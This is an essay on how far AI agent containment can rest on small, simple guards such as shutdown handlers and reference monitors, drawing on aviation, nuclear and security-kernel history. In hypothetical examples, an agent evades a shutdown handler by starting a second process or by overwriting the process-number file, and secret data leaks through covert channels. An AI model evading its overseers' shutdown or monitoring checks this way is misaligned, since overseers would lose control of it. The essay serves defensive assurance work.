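# How Much Safety Can Rest on a Component Because It Is Simple

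## The argument from simplicity

A guard is a component whose only job is to keep another system, the main system, from causing harm. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives the examples of control rods that drop into a nuclear reactor by gravity when operators lose active control, and relief valves that open at a set pressure regardless of what made the pressure rise. Software engineers also build guards, and lately they have built them around AI agents, which are programs in which a language model picks actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line or a browser. The case for relying on such a guard is usually the argument from simplicity, which says that safety should rest on the guard because it is small enough to check and the main system is too complicated to check.

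Four kinds of guard come up often. A shutdown handler ends the main system when it receives a stop signal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes one that the AI itself could trigger, an "extremely simple, fast, and reliable self-shutdown button". An output filter inspects what the main system is about to send and either passes it on or blocks it. A company might use one to block any email that contains a password. A tripwire raises an alarm or stops the main system when it detects a sign of trouble, such as an attempt to open a file that the main system has no reason to touch. A sandbox limits the main system to certain files, programs and network addresses. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the term confinement for this aim of letting a borrowed program work with data but not release it.

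For example, a 40-line shutdown handler might run beside an AI agent on a server, each as its own process (a running program). Twice a second, the handler checks a file for the word STOP, which an operator can write there. When the word appears, the handler reads the agent's process number from another file, tells the operating system to end the process with that number, writes a line to a log and exits. Most of the 40 lines deal with missing files and similar problems.

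The handler's specification, the exact statement of what it must do, fits in two sentences. Within one second of the word STOP appearing in the file, the handler orders the operating system to end the process with the recorded number. If the word does not appear, the handler gives no such order. The handler's interface is everything it uses to receive information and carry out its decisions. Here, the interface consists of the two files and the operating system's command for ending a process.

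A simple component's trusted computing base is larger than the component itself. It includes all the hardware, software and procedures that must work for the safety claim to hold, such as the operating system, the disk, the processor and the sheet of paper that tells the night shift where to write STOP. Published designs define the base in much the same way. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents, includes the monitor, the layer that isolates the agent and the host computer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) moves trust out of the language model and into a "small, auditable" base with five parts: a parser, a permissions engine, an information-flow checker, the tool adapters and a log.

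Applied to the handler, the argument has four steps.

1. The handler is small.
2. Because it is small, someone can examine it completely, by reading every line, testing every case or proving it right.
3. Someone has done so and no fault remains, so the handler is correct.
4. Because the handler is correct, the whole arrangement is safe, even if the agent is not.

The argument is appealing largely because none of its steps refers to how the agent works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider it currently infeasible to understand the inner workings of most AI components well enough to vouch for them. They recommend trusting those components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler ones, some of which engineers can build and check by conventional means.

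### Where the argument comes from

Programmers still quote Tony Hoare for the idea behind the first three steps. In October 1965 he worked for Elliott Brothers, a British computer maker that had just abandoned a software project after more than thirty man-years of work. A week after the inquest into the project, he watched the committee in charge of the programming language ALGOL set aside a clear draft by Niklaus Wirth for a more ambitious and barely comprehensible one. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) concluded that there are two ways to design software, which are to make it "so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies" or "so complicated that there are no obvious deficiencies".

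Hoare's joke depends on where the word "obvious" sits. A reader can see that the simple design has no faults, but merely fails to see any in the complicated one. Simplicity counts as evidence here because it makes inspection informative. Hoare added that the simple way is much harder and requires a willingness to accept limited objectives, so designers achieve simplicity partly by having the design do less. He was talking about programming languages and whole software products, not guards, so step 4 is not his.

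Saltzer and Schroeder wrote specifically about protection mechanisms, and their version is closer to the argument as people use it now. They called the principle economy of mechanism: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." The page is still used in teaching, and Levchenko (2017) reproduces all of it in *Principles*, a set of slides for a university course on computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a good reason for the principle. People discover most bugs by running into them, but ordinary use doesn't reveal a bug that opens an unwanted path to protected data, because people doing ordinary work never try that path. Someone therefore has to inspect the software line by line and physically examine the hardware, which is practical only if the design is small. Penetration exercises of the time also supported their argument, since testers had obtained information without authorization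 from every one of a large number of general-purpose systems.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) lists eight design principles, the first of which is economy of mechanism, or keeping the design small and simple. Another, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The paper therefore does not rely on smallness alone for security.

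Moon and Varshney make about the purest recent version of this argument for AI. They prove that an agentic framework, the layer of ordinary software through which an agent acts on the world, keeps to its policy whatever the AI does. The proof represents the AI as a procedure with no body, which may return any action that the framework's list of action types allows, and the framework must keep to its policy for every possible sequence of these actions. Moon and Varshney carried this out for PocketFlow, a minimal framework, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The guarantee holds regardless of the AI's training or ability, and they call it independent of alignment because it also holds whether or not the AI has the goals its makers wanted.

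The proof holds only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified layer. The policy, the Dafny verifier and its compiler all remain in the trusted base. The proof does not cover faults in the operating system or hardware, or properties such as truthfulness, which depend on what the agent's words mean.

The same reasoning appears in work that doesn't mention guards. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI can safely write proofs about software even if it hallucinates, because a proof checker will reject invalid proofs, and the checker is "a small amount of code that is itself verified". In this example, the language model is the main system and the checker is the guard.

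### Four claims inside the argument

Step 3 concerns 40 lines of code, while step 4 concerns a server, an agent and whatever the agent can damage. Step 4 follows from step 3 only if four things are true.

1. The guard meets its specification.
2. The specification captures the hazard.
3. The guard always gets its say, receives true information and has its way, and nothing can alter it.
4. The guard's surroundings are as its designers assumed.

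Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, offers a way to keep such claims apart. A requirement, R, is a condition in the world that the customer wants. A specification, S, is a condition on the events and states that the machine shares with the world, the only things it can sense or control. An environment assertion, E, describes what holds in the world whatever the machine does. The engineer then has to show that

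E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from E and S together, with no further knowledge of the world. Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at a floor, but the machine can only switch a motor and read a sensor. It manages because the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops, which leaves it a quarter of an inch short. Fit a different brake, and a program that still meets its specification to the letter will stop the car in the wrong place.

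For the handler, R might be that the agent does nothing more from two seconds after the operator writes STOP. The specification gives the handler one second to order the process to end. Suppose E adds that the operator's word reaches the file, that the other file holds the right process number, that the operating system ends a process within one second of an order, and that the handler gets its regular turn on the processor. It follows that the process with the recorded number ends within two seconds, which is not quite R, because R covers anything the agent does.

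Claim 2 can fail in this gap. If the agent has started a second process to finish its work, the handler ends the first on schedule but the second keeps running, even though all 40 lines work as intended. This could equally count as a failure of claim 4, which would then rest on the false assumption that the agent is a single process. The classification hardly matters, since reading the code would not reveal the problem either way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, concedes the general point that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what users and the system need, and that checking this remains an open research problem.

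Claim 1 fails in a more familiar way, through an ordinary bug. Suppose the handler checks whether the file's entire content is the four letters STOP, but the operator's text editor has added an invisible line break. The comparison returns false and the agent keeps running. The first rehearsal with that editor would expose the bug. Bloomfield and Rushby class the search for such faults as verification, which people can in principle do with perfect accuracy. They separate it from validation, which means showing that the requirements secure safety in the intended environment. An assessor who hesitates to call even 40 lines correct can instead estimate the component's probability of imperfection, which is the chance that it has any fault that could make it fail its safety task.

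Claim 3 concerns the interface. Jackson's scheme would put most of it under E, but it deserves separate treatment because the interface is where the main system can reach the guard. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted computing base, so every interface the model can reach has to withstand hostile use. If the agent can write to the file that holds its process number, it can put another program's number there, and the handler will then end the wrong process and log a success. *Kairos* accordingly requires its monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to validate. These are James Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, an idealised guard over every access to protected resources.

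False information does not require an attacker, however. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, as Jackson recounts, a control panel showed an open valve as shut because the indicator registered the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not the valve's position. Guards can also be bypassed without an attacker, because people switch them off to save time. Hoare's compiler at Elliott checked every array index while a program ran, and when the firm asked customers whether they would like an option to turn the checks off, they unanimously said no. But he was appalled that language designers and users had still not learned the lesson by 1980. The program on the server also may not be the one that somebody examined. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a blog post by an engineer who builds systems for issuing digital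 certificates, points out that an attacker who swaps a tiny trusted service for a tiny lookalike gains everything the service had access to.

As for claim 4, if the agent goes wrong by taking all the processor time, the handler waits minutes for a turn, so the fault that makes the stop necessary also delays it. Bloomfield and Rushby think assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and fault-prone part of building a system. Jackson adds that E has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is in place, and a new machine changes people's habits. A night shift that knows about the handler may stop watching the agent, and then nobody will be there to write STOP.

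### Omission and commission

A guard can fail in two ways. In a failure of omission, it does not act when it should, as when the operator writes STOP and the agent keeps running. In a failure of commission, it acts when it should not, as when the handler ends a healthy agent because a stray note in the file contains the word STOP. A wrong process number can cause both failures at once, because the handler kills an unrelated program and leaves the agent running.

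Saltzer and Schroeder observed that when a mechanism that lists what it permits has a fault, it tends to refuse something it should have allowed, and users complain. A faulty mechanism that lists what it forbids tends to let something through instead, which may never show up in normal use. The handler is closer to the second kind because it does nothing until it finds a particular word. Most of its faults will therefore leave the agent running, and nobody will notice them until somebody needs to stop it. A designer could instead make the handler end the agent unless a fresh RUN arrives every second. Many of the same faults would then repeatedly end healthy agents, and people would notice.

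Step 4 of the argument does not cover that second kind of failure, which can be serious. Bloomfield and Rushby require a guard to detect all the hazards without excessive false alarms, and they give the example of a self-driving car whose guard triggers too easily. The main system may correctly work out that a manoeuvre is safe and the best available, but still have to choose a worse one because the best one would set off the emergency brake.

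## When a component is simple enough to check completely

The second step in the argument from simplicity is that someone can examine the guard completely because it is small. Aviation and nuclear regulators have had to decide when to accept this step, because a manufacturer who can establish it may skip much other work, and they don't base that decision on size.

### What regulators mean by simple

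The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies custom aircraft chips as simple or complex. Under its advisory circular AC 20-152A, *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), a chip is simple only if a comprehensive combination of tests and analyses can ensure that it works correctly "under all foreseeable operating conditions with no anomalous behavior", and complex otherwise. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the same test in *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), which the two agencies developed together.

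To apply the test, an assessor looks at how many functions and interfaces the chip has, how simple they are, how simply the chip processes or passes on signals, and whether its parts work independently. For digital designs, the FAA adds the number of independent clocks and the number of state machines (circuits that step through a fixed set of conditions, as a traffic light does). The assessor also counts each machine's states and transitions and checks whether the machines depend on one another. The list sets no limit on the number of transistors or lines of code.

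Most of these criteria identify features that multiply the number of cases to check. Two independent clocks can drift into any alignment, so the same two signals may arrive in either order. Ten state machines with eight states each have 80 states to check if they don't interact, but about 1.07 billion joint states (8¹⁰) if they do. This is why the FAA warns that "an item constructed entirely from simple items may itself be complex".

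A simple chip needs less documentation, but the manufacturer still has to define and verify all of the chip's functions, control its versions and check that the finished device matches the design. The chip's timing must also hold across the expected range of temperatures, supply voltages and manufacturing variations.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a more literal standard. Nuclear plants install several copies of a protection system so that one broken copy does not matter, but if all the copies run the same program, one hidden design defect can disable them together. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for the commission's own reviewers and now in its ninth revision, lets an applicant rule out such a defect by testing alone if the tests cover:

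- every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of them
- for analog inputs, which vary continuously as a temperature does, every combination over the whole operating range and in defined conditions above and below it
- every path that the logic can take
- every transition between modes of operation

Testers must compare every output with a result specified in advance, account for failures in which the system does something it should not, and work on a system that accurately represents the one the plant will install. The NRC considers digital control systems too complex to test fully, except for a few with relatively simple designs.

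### Counting the cases

A guard with eight on-off inputs and no memory has 2⁸, or 256, cases, and a technician could work through them in an afternoon. If the guard also has 16 bits of memory, its response may depend on which of 65,536 values the memory holds, which makes 256 × 65,536, or about 16.8 million, cases. A computer that simulates a billion cases a second can check them all in about a sixtieth of a second, but testing real relays at one case a second would take more than six months.

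The NRC also asks for testing of every sequence of inputs, and the number of possible sequences has no upper limit for a device that runs for years. The number of cases to test is still finite because past inputs can affect the device only through what it has stored. If testers can load each stored value, apply each input, and read both the output and the next stored value, then the 16.8 million cases cover every sequence, however long. If they can reach only the device's outer connections, they first have to find a sequence of inputs that leads to each stored value, which is much harder.

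A component with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ cases to test, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, even if it has no memory. At a billion tests a second, that takes 585 years. The 40-line shutdown handler already has about this many cases, since the four characters it compares with STOP take up 32 bits and a process number commonly takes up another 32.

A tester can instead check the two inputs separately, because the code that recognises STOP never uses the process number. This takes about 8.6 billion cases and less than nine seconds at the same speed. The shortcut depends on someone having read the code and seen that the inputs do not interact, which is why the FAA asks for analyses as well as tests. The count also assumes that the file holds exactly four characters. The invisible line break that made the handler fail earlier is a fifth, so the handler could pass all 8.6 billion tests and still fail to recognise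 the operator's STOP command.

Checking every case also requires knowing the right answer for each one. *Preliminary Results of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study for Software* (Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) calls this the oracle problem. An engineer can write the answers for 256 cases by hand, but a second program has to generate them for 16.8 million. If its programmer misread the specification in the same way as the guard's programmer, both programs will give the same wrong answers.

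A machine-checked proof treats the inputs as unknowns, so it covers all their values at once without enumerating them. Statistical testing covers only some of the values and estimates a failure rate.

### Analog inputs and practical substitutes

Analog inputs also make complete testing difficult. Nuclear Automation Engineering (2020), a consulting firm, pointed out in comments on a draft of the NRC guidance that an analog input has infinitely many test points over its range and infinitely many upward and downward transitions from any steady value. The firm accepted that a finite set of tests could support a qualitative judgment about less important systems, but said it could not support a deterministic claim about the most important ones. In its 2024 revision, the NRC still asks for tests over the entire range.

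Temperature and pressure vary continuously, but a digital device first converts them to numbers. A 12-bit converter, for example, can produce only 4,096 values, and two such inputs give 16.8 million combinations, so the logic behind them has a finite number of cases. The simplest devices can therefore still be checked completely. Most software that reads a sensor also smooths the signal, however, and a program that stores its last ten 12-bit readings has about 10³⁶ possible histories, which is too many to test. The converter itself is an analog part, so somebody also has to check it by other means.

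*Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Thomas and Scarola, 2018) reports that at least one nuclear upgrade project considered complete testing and found it impractical, and that the method had never proved practical even for a small digital device. The firm that later raised the objection about analog inputs appears to be Scarola's, so the two opinions are probably not independent. Thomas and Scarola still thought complete testing was worth pursuing, because many combinations of inputs and states are equivalent or have no effect on the safety function.

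To test a digital pressure sensor, Elks and colleagues replaced each input's full range with a few representative values, mostly at boundaries where programmers tend to make mistakes. They then tried every combination of values for each small group of inputs. This can work because most known software failures need only one or two inputs to have particular values. In a NASA database they cite, a single input triggered 67% of failures, at most two triggered 93%, and at most three triggered 98%. Across several kinds of software, the share approached 100% at six inputs.

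Elks and colleagues consider 20 on-off variables, ten decimal variables with ten representative values each, and ten integers with eight each. They estimate that 39,808 tests would cover the four-way combinations, while covering every combination of the same values would take about 10²⁵ tests. An error in the logarithm seems to have inflated the 39,808 figure, but the formula gives only a rough estimate anyway. Tests of one filtering routine in the sensor found failures in which the result was infinity or not a number.

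Elks and colleagues state that the method rests on two assumptions. The representative values must represent the rest, and no fault can depend on more inputs at once than the tests combine. The failure statistics support the second assumption only for faults that somebody has found, and a fault that appears only when eight inputs have particular values at once is the sort that people miss. Gautham, Hite and colleagues (2021) continued the work under the name pseudo-exhaustive testing. The name is fair, because the method is a good way to find faults in a small guard but doesn't establish that none remain.

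### Type A and Type B components

Components also wear out and break, and here too simplicity counts in their favor under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, each level covers a tenfold range in the probability of failure on demand. According to *Concepts and Requirements*, a Norwegian course text, SIL 1 covers one failure in 10 demands to one in 100, and SIL 4 covers one in 10,000 to one in 100,000.

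Part 2 of the standard puts components into two classes. As Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, summarise the rule, a Type A component meets three conditions:

1. Engineers have defined all the ways in which it and its parts can fail.
2. They can completely determine how it behaves when it has a fault.
3. Dependable data support the failure rates that its maker claims.

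A component that fails any of these conditions is Type B. Size is not one of the conditions either, so a tiny new component would be Type B because it has no track record.

The class affects the highest level that a designer may claim. So does the safe failure fraction, the share of a component's failures that are either harmless or detected by its self-tests:

| Safe failure fraction | Type A, no spare | Type B, no spare | Type A, one spare | Type B, one spare |
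|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | Not allowed | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 1 | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

A designer can usually claim one level higher for a Type A component than for a Type B one, which means a failure probability about ten times lower. This can also make a second component unnecessary. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a smart sensor, often Type B, with a safe failure fraction of 85%. The designer has to install a second sensor to reach SIL 2, but by the same table a single Type A sensor with that fraction could be enough. The advantage disappears once the fraction reaches 99%, because almost every failure is then harmless or detected.

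All of this concerns random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks or a memory cell that degrades. The standard has separate requirements for design mistakes and for software faults. A system must meet all three sets of requirements, and the weakest result sets its level. Even if the server's hardware were rated Type A, the shutdown handler would get no credit for being 40 lines long.

The size of the bonus also has a weak basis. *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2009) explains that the limits exist to stop designers choosing a hardware layout from calculated failure rates alone. In their slides, Lundteigen and Rausand ask what the table is based on and whether such rules give false comfort, though they conclude that the rules are useful for preserving good practice. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable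 electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the two classes and has a separate table for each. The IEC closed its vote on that edition on 13 November 2026.

### Short programs that resist analysis

The busy beaver problem shows that a program can be short and still hard to understand. Tibor Radó posed it in 1962 for Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write one cell at a time on an endless tape. A machine with five states and two symbols has a program of ten entries. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or stops the machine. The problem is to find the longest run, starting from a blank tape, of any such machine that eventually stops.

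There are about 17 trillion of these programs. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this was the record required showing that every other program either stops no later or runs forever. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a machine-checked proof only in 2024.

These programs take no input, so each has one test case by the counting method above. But the test may never end, and a machine that has run for a trillion steps without stopping might stop on the next one. To find out whether it ever stops, someone has to understand what the machine is doing, and for a few of the ten-entry programs that took years.

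Guards are much easier to check than the hardest five-state machines, which are the most difficult of 17 trillion. A real device has finite memory, and its programmer can limit every loop. Most short programs that people write on purpose are also easy to follow. But an assessor who wants to rely on this should ask for bounded loops and a fixed amount of memory, because a 40-line limit guarantees neither.

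### Faults per line and per component

Even if nobody has checked a guard completely, its small size might be statistical evidence that it has few faults. Studies of real software support this to a degree, but small components have more faults than you would expect from their line counts.

*Software Errors and Complexity* (Basili and Perricone, 1984) analysed errors in about 90,000 lines of Fortran for planning satellite missions. Modules of up to 50 lines had 16 errors per thousand executable lines, while modules of more than 200 lines had 6.4. At those rates, a 40-line module would have 0.64 errors on average and a 400-line module about 2.6, so a module a tenth as long would still have about a quarter as many errors. The counts include only errors that people found, mostly before the software was in regular use, so they indicate how many mistakes programmers make, not how many remain in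 the finished software.

Small components can have more faults per line without being more likely to contain a fault. *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El Emam et al., 2002) showed that dividing by size can produce this pattern by itself. If every module had exactly one fault, 50-line modules would have 20 faults per thousand lines and 500-line modules only 2. In the three C++ and Java systems studied, larger components had more faults, with no threshold below which the relationship changed. A designer who shrinks a guard can therefore expect fewer faults, but cannot expect zero faults at any size.

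Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System*, studied two releases of an Ericsson telephone switching system. Complexity measures predicted faults no better than a count of lines of code did, and neither predicted them well. About 20% of the modules contained 60% of the faults that testers found before release.

Fenton and Ohlsson also compared those faults with the ones that later appeared in service. In the first release, 93% of the faults found in testing were in modules that then had no faults in operation, perhaps because testers had worked hardest on those modules or because customers rarely used them. The second explanation matters for a guard, which may go years before its first real demand and can look faultless until then.

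## Reference monitors and security kernels

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The alternatives, a separate machine for each level of secrecy or a top clearance for every user, were expensive. But a spy with an ordinary account on a shared machine could run programs on the same computer that held secret data, and the operating systems of the time had no adequate defense against a hostile program.

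Between July 1971 and August 1972, teams from the intelligence community attacked DIAOLS, a Defense Intelligence Agency system that ran on the GECOS III operating system, and ended up controlling it from a remote terminal (Van Vleck, *B2 Security Evaluation*). Anderson (1972), in an Air Force panel's report titled *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, noted that no known team attacking a system to test its security had yet failed.

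The panel did not think more such tests would solve the problem. A successful break-in reveals some flaws but not whether others remain. The system's security is still unknown after a failed attempt, because the testers may simply have lacked skill. The panel wanted a design whose security somebody could demonstrate, and thought it might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified computers by 20 to 40 percent.

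### Three requirements

The panel built its proposal on the reference monitor, which checks every access by a program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements this idea.

A reference monitor must be tamperproof, because its checks are useless if a user's program can change them. The panel also worried that any of the people who write and maintain the mechanism could leave a hidden way in. The panel therefore wanted security functions gathered into one or a few modules, written in a controlled setting by staff with security clearances.

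The mechanism must also always be invoked. Anderson reasoned that if the system suspends the checks for certain programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamperproof and small enough to verify. Designers later found this condition very hard to meet.

Finally, the mechanism must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because someone has to establish that it works correctly in all cases and that nothing bypasses it. Smallness adds no protection of its own. A huge mechanism would protect the data just as well if it had no faults and no program could alter or avoid it, but nobody would be able to tell that it did. If programs can avoid a mechanism, it is useless even if it is tiny and someone has checked it carefully.

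Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, as GECOS III was by then known. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware check was not always invoked. The operating system itself also failed the requirements for a reference monitor. It was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, and the successful break-ins had already shown that it couldn't protect itself.

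Beyond the three requirements, the panel assumed that the system correctly identifies its users, that guards and locks protect the building, that nobody can tap or alter communications, and that the hardware works.

### An access request, step by step

The panel called the software part of such a mechanism a security kernel. MITRE, a research organization that works for the US government, built the first prototype in 1974. It had fewer than 20 subroutines and under 1,000 lines of code, according to Jaeger's *Operating System Security* (2008).

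Scomp, a later system from the computer maker Honeywell, shows how a kernel handles a request. Scomp had four levels of privilege, called rings. The kernel ran in ring 0, other trusted software in rings 1 and 2, and users' programs in ring 3. Suppose a program working for a user with a Secret clearance wants to read a Confidential file:

1. The program asks the kernel for access to the segment of memory that holds the file. The hardware controls the passage from ring 3 to the inner rings.
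2. The kernel compares the program's level with the file's. A program may read only at or below its own level, so the kernel allows this request.
3. The kernel builds a descriptor, a record of which segment the program may use and in what way. It keeps the descriptor and gives the program only a reference to it.
4. The program uses the reference to read the file. Special hardware checks each access against the descriptor and refuses a write if the descriptor permits only reading.

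The kernel applies the policy once, in step 2, and the hardware enforces the result on every access after that. The program never holds the descriptor, so it can't edit its own permissions.

The policy also restricts writing through a rule called the star property, which lets a program write only at or above its own level. Without this rule, if a user with a Top Secret clearance unknowingly started a hostile program, the program could copy Top Secret data into an unclassified file.

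### What became of the kernels

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for rating the security of computer systems. Its ratings ran from D at the bottom through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. B3 required designers to remove functions unrelated to security from the kernel and to work hard to minimize complexity. A1 required the same functions as B3, plus formal methods of design and verification.

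Multics was a time-sharing system that MIT had helped design with security as an explicit goal. It predated the idea of a minimal kernel, and by 1974 its ring 0 had grown to about 44,000 lines, with another 10,000 in trusted processes outside it. Security code was so mixed with other code that nobody could feasibly verify it all. Honeywell, MIT and the Air Force tried to extract a small kernel, and their prototypes looked likely to halve ring 0. But they also noticeably slowed the system, and nobody had the resources to fix that, so none of this work reached customers.

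Honeywell submitted the larger version for a B2 rating instead. During the evaluation in 1984, testers listed 106 possible flaws, investigated 84 and confirmed 70. About three quarters of the confirmed flaws were not exploitable, but five let an attacker take over the whole system. Olin Sibert, a Multics expert on the evaluation team, had been confident the team would find nothing serious. On the evening after the first day of brainstorming, he wrote a working attack that hid a forged directory entry in the 168 characters Multics allowed for a file path.

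Most of the flaws were simple programming mistakes, and none was in the design. This is decent evidence for the panel's third requirement, because serious faults remained in a kernel too large to check completely, despite a sound architecture and careful programmers. Multics received its B2 rating in 1985, and its owners cancelled it in June 1986, the month the final evaluation report came out.

KSOS, from Ford Aerospace, was more ambitious. Its design, summarized in a 1978 report in UC Davis' *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*, aimed at a commercially viable system for the PDP-11/70 minicomputer. KSOS ran UNIX programs by emulating UNIX on top of a kernel. The senior staff who wrote the Orange Book expected it to earn an A1 rating, but the evaluators objected, and by 1990 it had no rating of B2 or higher.

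Honeywell originally planned to emulate UNIX on Scomp too. As Jaeger explains, Scomp's designers judged this too slow and not secure enough. For example, UNIX copies data straight into a program's memory, while Scomp keeps the data in a segment that needs separate authorization. UNIX also lets a program pass its open files to programs that it starts, which can leak data. The designers therefore gave Scomp its own interface, and programmers had to write applications for it. The designers also built custom hardware to make the checks fast.

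Scomp earned an A1 rating and lasted the longest of these four systems. Its operating system had 23 processes for trusted functions and a kernel written in Pascal. In 2010 the defense company BAE Systems still sold a descendant that ran on ordinary Intel processors. The formal work on the kernel showed that its top-level specification enforced the military's rules, which is a weaker result than a proof about the code.

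Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX security kernel followed another of the Air Force panel's suggestions by dividing one physical machine into several virtual machines, each able to run a whole operating system. Digital aimed for an A1 rating but cancelled the product. Van Vleck says it did so because too few customers wanted to buy it and because network support and graphical interfaces would have cost too much to develop and evaluate.

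The second reason applies to kernels in general. A small core is affordable to check once, but customers want new functions, and some of these require changes to the core or to other evaluated software. Multics avoided part of this cost because its evaluation left out internet networking. Even so, after it was rated, every change to its security software needed a second audit by specially trained reviewers. Evaluators also read the criteria more strictly as threats grew, so a company that applied later paid more for the same rating.

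### Trusted processes

Kernels had a second problem, which came more from their rules than from their market. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby 1981) illustrates it with the program that manages a shared printer. This program has to read files at every level of secrecy, so it runs at the highest. Once it has printed a Confidential file, it should delete the temporary copy, but deletion counts as writing, and the star property forbids the program to write below its own level. If the kernel enforces the rule, used copies pile up. If all the copies are kept at the highest level so that the program can delete them, most users can't check on their own print jobs.

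Designers solved this by exempting the printer program from the rule, which made it a trusted process. KSOS had trusted processes for printing, for backing up and restoring data, and for parts of its network connection. Multics had 10,000 lines of code in trusted processes, almost a quarter the size of ring 0. By the panel's reasoning about exempted programs, all of this code belongs to the trusted computing base, and someone has to check it as thoroughly as the kernel.

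Rushby thought nobody knew how to do that. The existing theory covered kernels that applied one rule to everything, but it did not explain when an exemption was safe. He wrote of the kernel and its trusted processes together that "we do not know what it is that we have to prove".

His best example is the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. Messages could go up freely, but a human officer had to approve each message that went down. The designers built the guard on the KSOS kernel, which allowed information to flow only upward, so trusted processes had to carry every downward message. These were the dangerous messages the guard existed to control, and the kernel, though it may have been sound, did little to make them safe. Verifying the trusted processes took far more resources than planned.

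### Covert channels

A kernel can also enforce every rule correctly and still leak information, because programs on the same machine share resources other than files, such as disk space. Suppose a Top Secret program and an unclassified one use the same disk. The Top Secret program fills the disk to signal a 1 and frees some space to signal a 0. The unclassified program tries to create a small file every second and records whether it succeeds. Neither program opens the other's files, but information passes from Top Secret to unclassified through what security engineers call a covert channel.

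During the Multics evaluation, one engineer wrote a tool that sent data from higher to lower security levels at up to 110 baud, the speed of an old teletype. At roughly ten characters a second, it would take a little over three minutes to send a typed page of 2,000 characters. Another engineer then wrote a program that slowed Multics down whenever it detected someone using one of a known set of channels.

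Jaeger says that designers can in theory remove every channel that works through stored state, such as the free space on a disk. They cannot completely remove channels that work through timing, because every program can observe how long its own operations take. Modern processors also leak information through timing. Designers can blur the timing, but only by delaying fast operations to match slow ones, which slows the whole system.

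Covert channels are an example of a hazard that a specification can miss. The Air Force wanted to keep secret information from leaking, but the kernel's specification covered only access to a list of objects. Free disk space was not on that list, so a proof that the kernel met its specification would not have revealed a leak through it.

### A kernel that does less

Rushby, who four decades later co-wrote the advice to surround AI components with simpler ones, thought the kernels were designed to do the wrong job. They imposed one policy on the whole system, but a printer program needs different rules from a file store. He suggested that designers first imagine each part of the system on its own computer, with wires only between the parts that need to communicate. A few of these computers would do security work and would need verification. The others would not, because the missing wires would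 provide enough protection.

He gave the example of a device that encrypts a computer's traffic before it enters a network. One component handles the computer's side, another handles the network's side, and an encryption unit sits between them. The two sides must also exchange some addressing information unencrypted, so a second wire bypasses the encryption unit. The software on the computer's side is too large to verify and might send secret data down the bypass, so a small component called a censor checks that everything on that wire looks like legitimate addressing information.

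Separate boxes are expensive, so Rushby proposed a separation kernel, which makes one processor behave like the collection of boxes. The kernel keeps the components apart and allows communication only along the listed channels. It doesn't use classifications such as Top Secret and enforces no secrecy policy. The verifier has to show that each component behaves as if it had a machine to itself, apart from those channels. The censor needs its own proof, and neither proof depends on the details of the other.

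But the separation kernel guarantees less than the older kernels did, and someone still has to work out what the censor, the file store and the printer program must each do. Rushby admitted that this was a formidable task, but argued that the same interactions existed in the older designs and were only harder to see there. The censor also can't stop every leak, because the software behind it can still hide data in messages that look legitimate. Rushby claimed only that a fairly simple censor could reduce the rate of leakage to an acceptable level.

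Three years later, in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) was still critical of the older design. He complained that security kernels tended to be large, complex and unstructured because designers put every trusted function into them.

### Evidence from Linux

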